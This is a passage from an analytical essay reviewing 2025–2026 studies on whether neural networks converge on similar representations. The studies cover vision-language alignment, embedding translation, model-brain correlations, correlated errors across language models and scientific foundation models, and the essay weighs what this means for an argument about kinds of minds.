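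*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic limitation. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored at least 0.35 even in the enlarged collections. The vision and language models still agreed when the test counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, so they evidently share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

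Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models didn't continue the trend in which models with higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning were more like vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this to the captions. With Wikipedia's short and noisy captions, the correlation between a language model's test score and its likeness to a vision model was 0.46. With careful human-written descriptions, it was 0.66, and it stayed at 0.59 when the researchers cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics problems had no significant correlation with likeness to a vision model. Likeness scores between vision and language models rose above 0.3, but models of the same kind scored about 0.5 with each other.

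Vision and language models are therefore partly alike, but the cause remains uncertain. People wrote the captions about things they could see, so human interests shape both sides of the comparison.

Architecture can also make models alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with networks of the same type that had random weights. On a common measure of similarity, the random networks scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612, so training had made the models less alike. A network's width can inflate this measure, so the exact numbers may be misleading. The inputs may also contribute to the similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the data as well as the model, and that researchers don't agree on what networks are converging towards. Random weights are less likely to explain the similarity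 between vision and language models, because those models receive completely different inputs.

### Translating between models

Some text models turn a whole passage into one list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program that translates one model's embeddings into another's without matched examples. They gave it one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages. The program learned a translation that produced embeddings resembling the second model's, preserved the distances between passages, and recovered the original numbers when reversed.

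The translation can work only if the two models arrange passages in a similar pattern, as someone could match two unlabelled maps of a country by their shapes. To test it, the researchers translated embeddings from one model and looked for the closest of 8,192 candidates from the other. For the models Granite and GTR, the closest candidate was the right one 99% of the time. On medical records, which differed from the training passages, this fell to about 60% when translating from Granite to GTR, and it was only 1% from GTR to a third model, E5.

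All these models learned from human writing and used related transformer designs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the world's structure from the effects of shared data and similar design. Two of the models matched perfectly in the main test even without translation, probably because both were built on an older network called BERT.

### Models and brains

Brain recordings test Cannell's position more directly. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared language models with the brain activity of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. The models' early layers best matched the brain's early responses to a word, and deeper layers matched later responses. This happened with both transformers and recurrent networks, which process text through a running memory, so the similarity doesn't depend on the transformer design.

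The match between language models and the brain is weak in absolute terms. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared 12 models with scans of the brain's language areas and found average correlations of about 0.07, or roughly half a percent of the variation. The researchers then mixed each model's units without changing any of the distances between its representations of sentences. The correlations fell by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another, so models and brains seem to match slightly in their individual units as well as in their overall arrangement.

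A low correlation with brain scans is far too weak to establish that models and brains learn the same functions. It doesn't show that they work very differently either, because brain scans are noisy. The people and the models had also both learned human language, which could explain the similarity even if very different minds would organise the world in other ways.

### Making the same mistakes

Shared wrong answers are better evidence that two models are alike than shared right answers, which may show only that both models know the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models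 shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for models that came from the same company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong answer that would fool people too, so *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also used mathematics problems without options. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of these problems, compared with the roughly 2% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The result rests on just 17 problems, but it suggests that nearly all current models share some difficulties.

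The models resemble one another more than they resemble people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to judge how hard exam questions were for students. The models' estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results, and agreed better with one another. Questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models. Teachers might also find such predictions difficult, so the low correlation doesn't by itself show how much models differ from people. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), however, human experts and models both rated teaching from classroom transcripts, and the models' ratings again matched one another more closely than they matched the experts'.

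Shared data and architecture are more likely to explain the models' shared errors than the world's structure is, because an error is a mismatch with the world. *Knowledge without Wisdom* suggests the common training objective and internet text as causes. In these studies, language models are fairly similar to one another and less similar to people. That supports Karpathy's view that they are a different kind of intelligence, but it doesn't show that many other kinds are possible.

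### Learning without human text

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the representations of 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins instead of ordinary text. Some models read a molecule as a string of symbols, and others receive the positions of its atoms in space. The representations of these two kinds of model were still more alike than those of the most similar vision and language models in earlier work. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to the best model's.

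Ordinary human writing can't explain most of this likeness. Architecture doesn't explain all of it either, since the training data had more influence on how models represented matter. Two models with very similar designs differed greatly when one was trained on small molecules and the other on materials. The likeness is the best evidence here that the world's structure can make networks alike, although scientists chose and simulated much of the data and several models were trained on the same data.

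On structures very different from those in training, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Networks can therefore be alike because they have all failed to learn something, so similarity alone doesn't show that their representations are accurate.

To separate the three explanations properly, researchers would have to vary data and architecture independently. For each explanation, the table shows the result to expect if it alone were true.

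| Systems compared | World's structure | Shared human data | Shared architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different architectures, both trained on human text | Alike | Alike | Different |
| Same architecture, only one trained on human text | Alike | Different | Alike |
| Different architectures, neither trained on human data | Alike | Different | Different |

All three probably contribute, so researchers would measure how much the similarity falls in each comparison. The comparison without any human data matters most for premise 5. Nobody can yet make it for general intelligence, because no broadly competent AI system has learned without human data. Training on online video wouldn't be enough, since people decide what to film. A better test would use robots of at least two very different designs that learn from their own sensors.

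Even a large sample of existing AI systems could misrepresent the range of possible systems. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to make AI reason as people do, and that they favour designs that suit the available chips. Both habits would make existing systems more alike than possible systems are.

### What convergence would mean for the argument

Suppose researchers try ten very different ways of building a general intelligence. If there is only one kind to find and each attempt has a 90% chance of reaching it, we should expect nine successes, all of the same kind. If each attempt has a 30% chance and every success is different, we should expect three successes of three kinds. So if someone explains the success of language models by strong convergence, their defense of premise 4 counts against premise 5.

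Both premises would be true if most of the ten attempts succeeded and produced different kinds of minds. Language models can't show this, because nearly all of them use the same basic method on overlapping data. We would therefore expect them to be alike even if other methods produced different kinds of minds.

Minds with similar abilities could still differ in goals and character, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies. Cannell accepts this, and says that agents with the same model of the world but different rewards might end up killing each other. The experiments with networks compare how systems represent their inputs or which answers they give, and none compares the systems' goals.

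Karpathy's contrast is mostly about those aims. A model that learned its concepts from people could share many of those concepts and still lack fear, ambition or any concern for its own survival. Training for user approval could give it a character that no animal has. Language models may therefore be fairly similar to us in how they represent the world but much less similar in what motivates them. So far, though, researchers have measured only the similarity in representations and answers.
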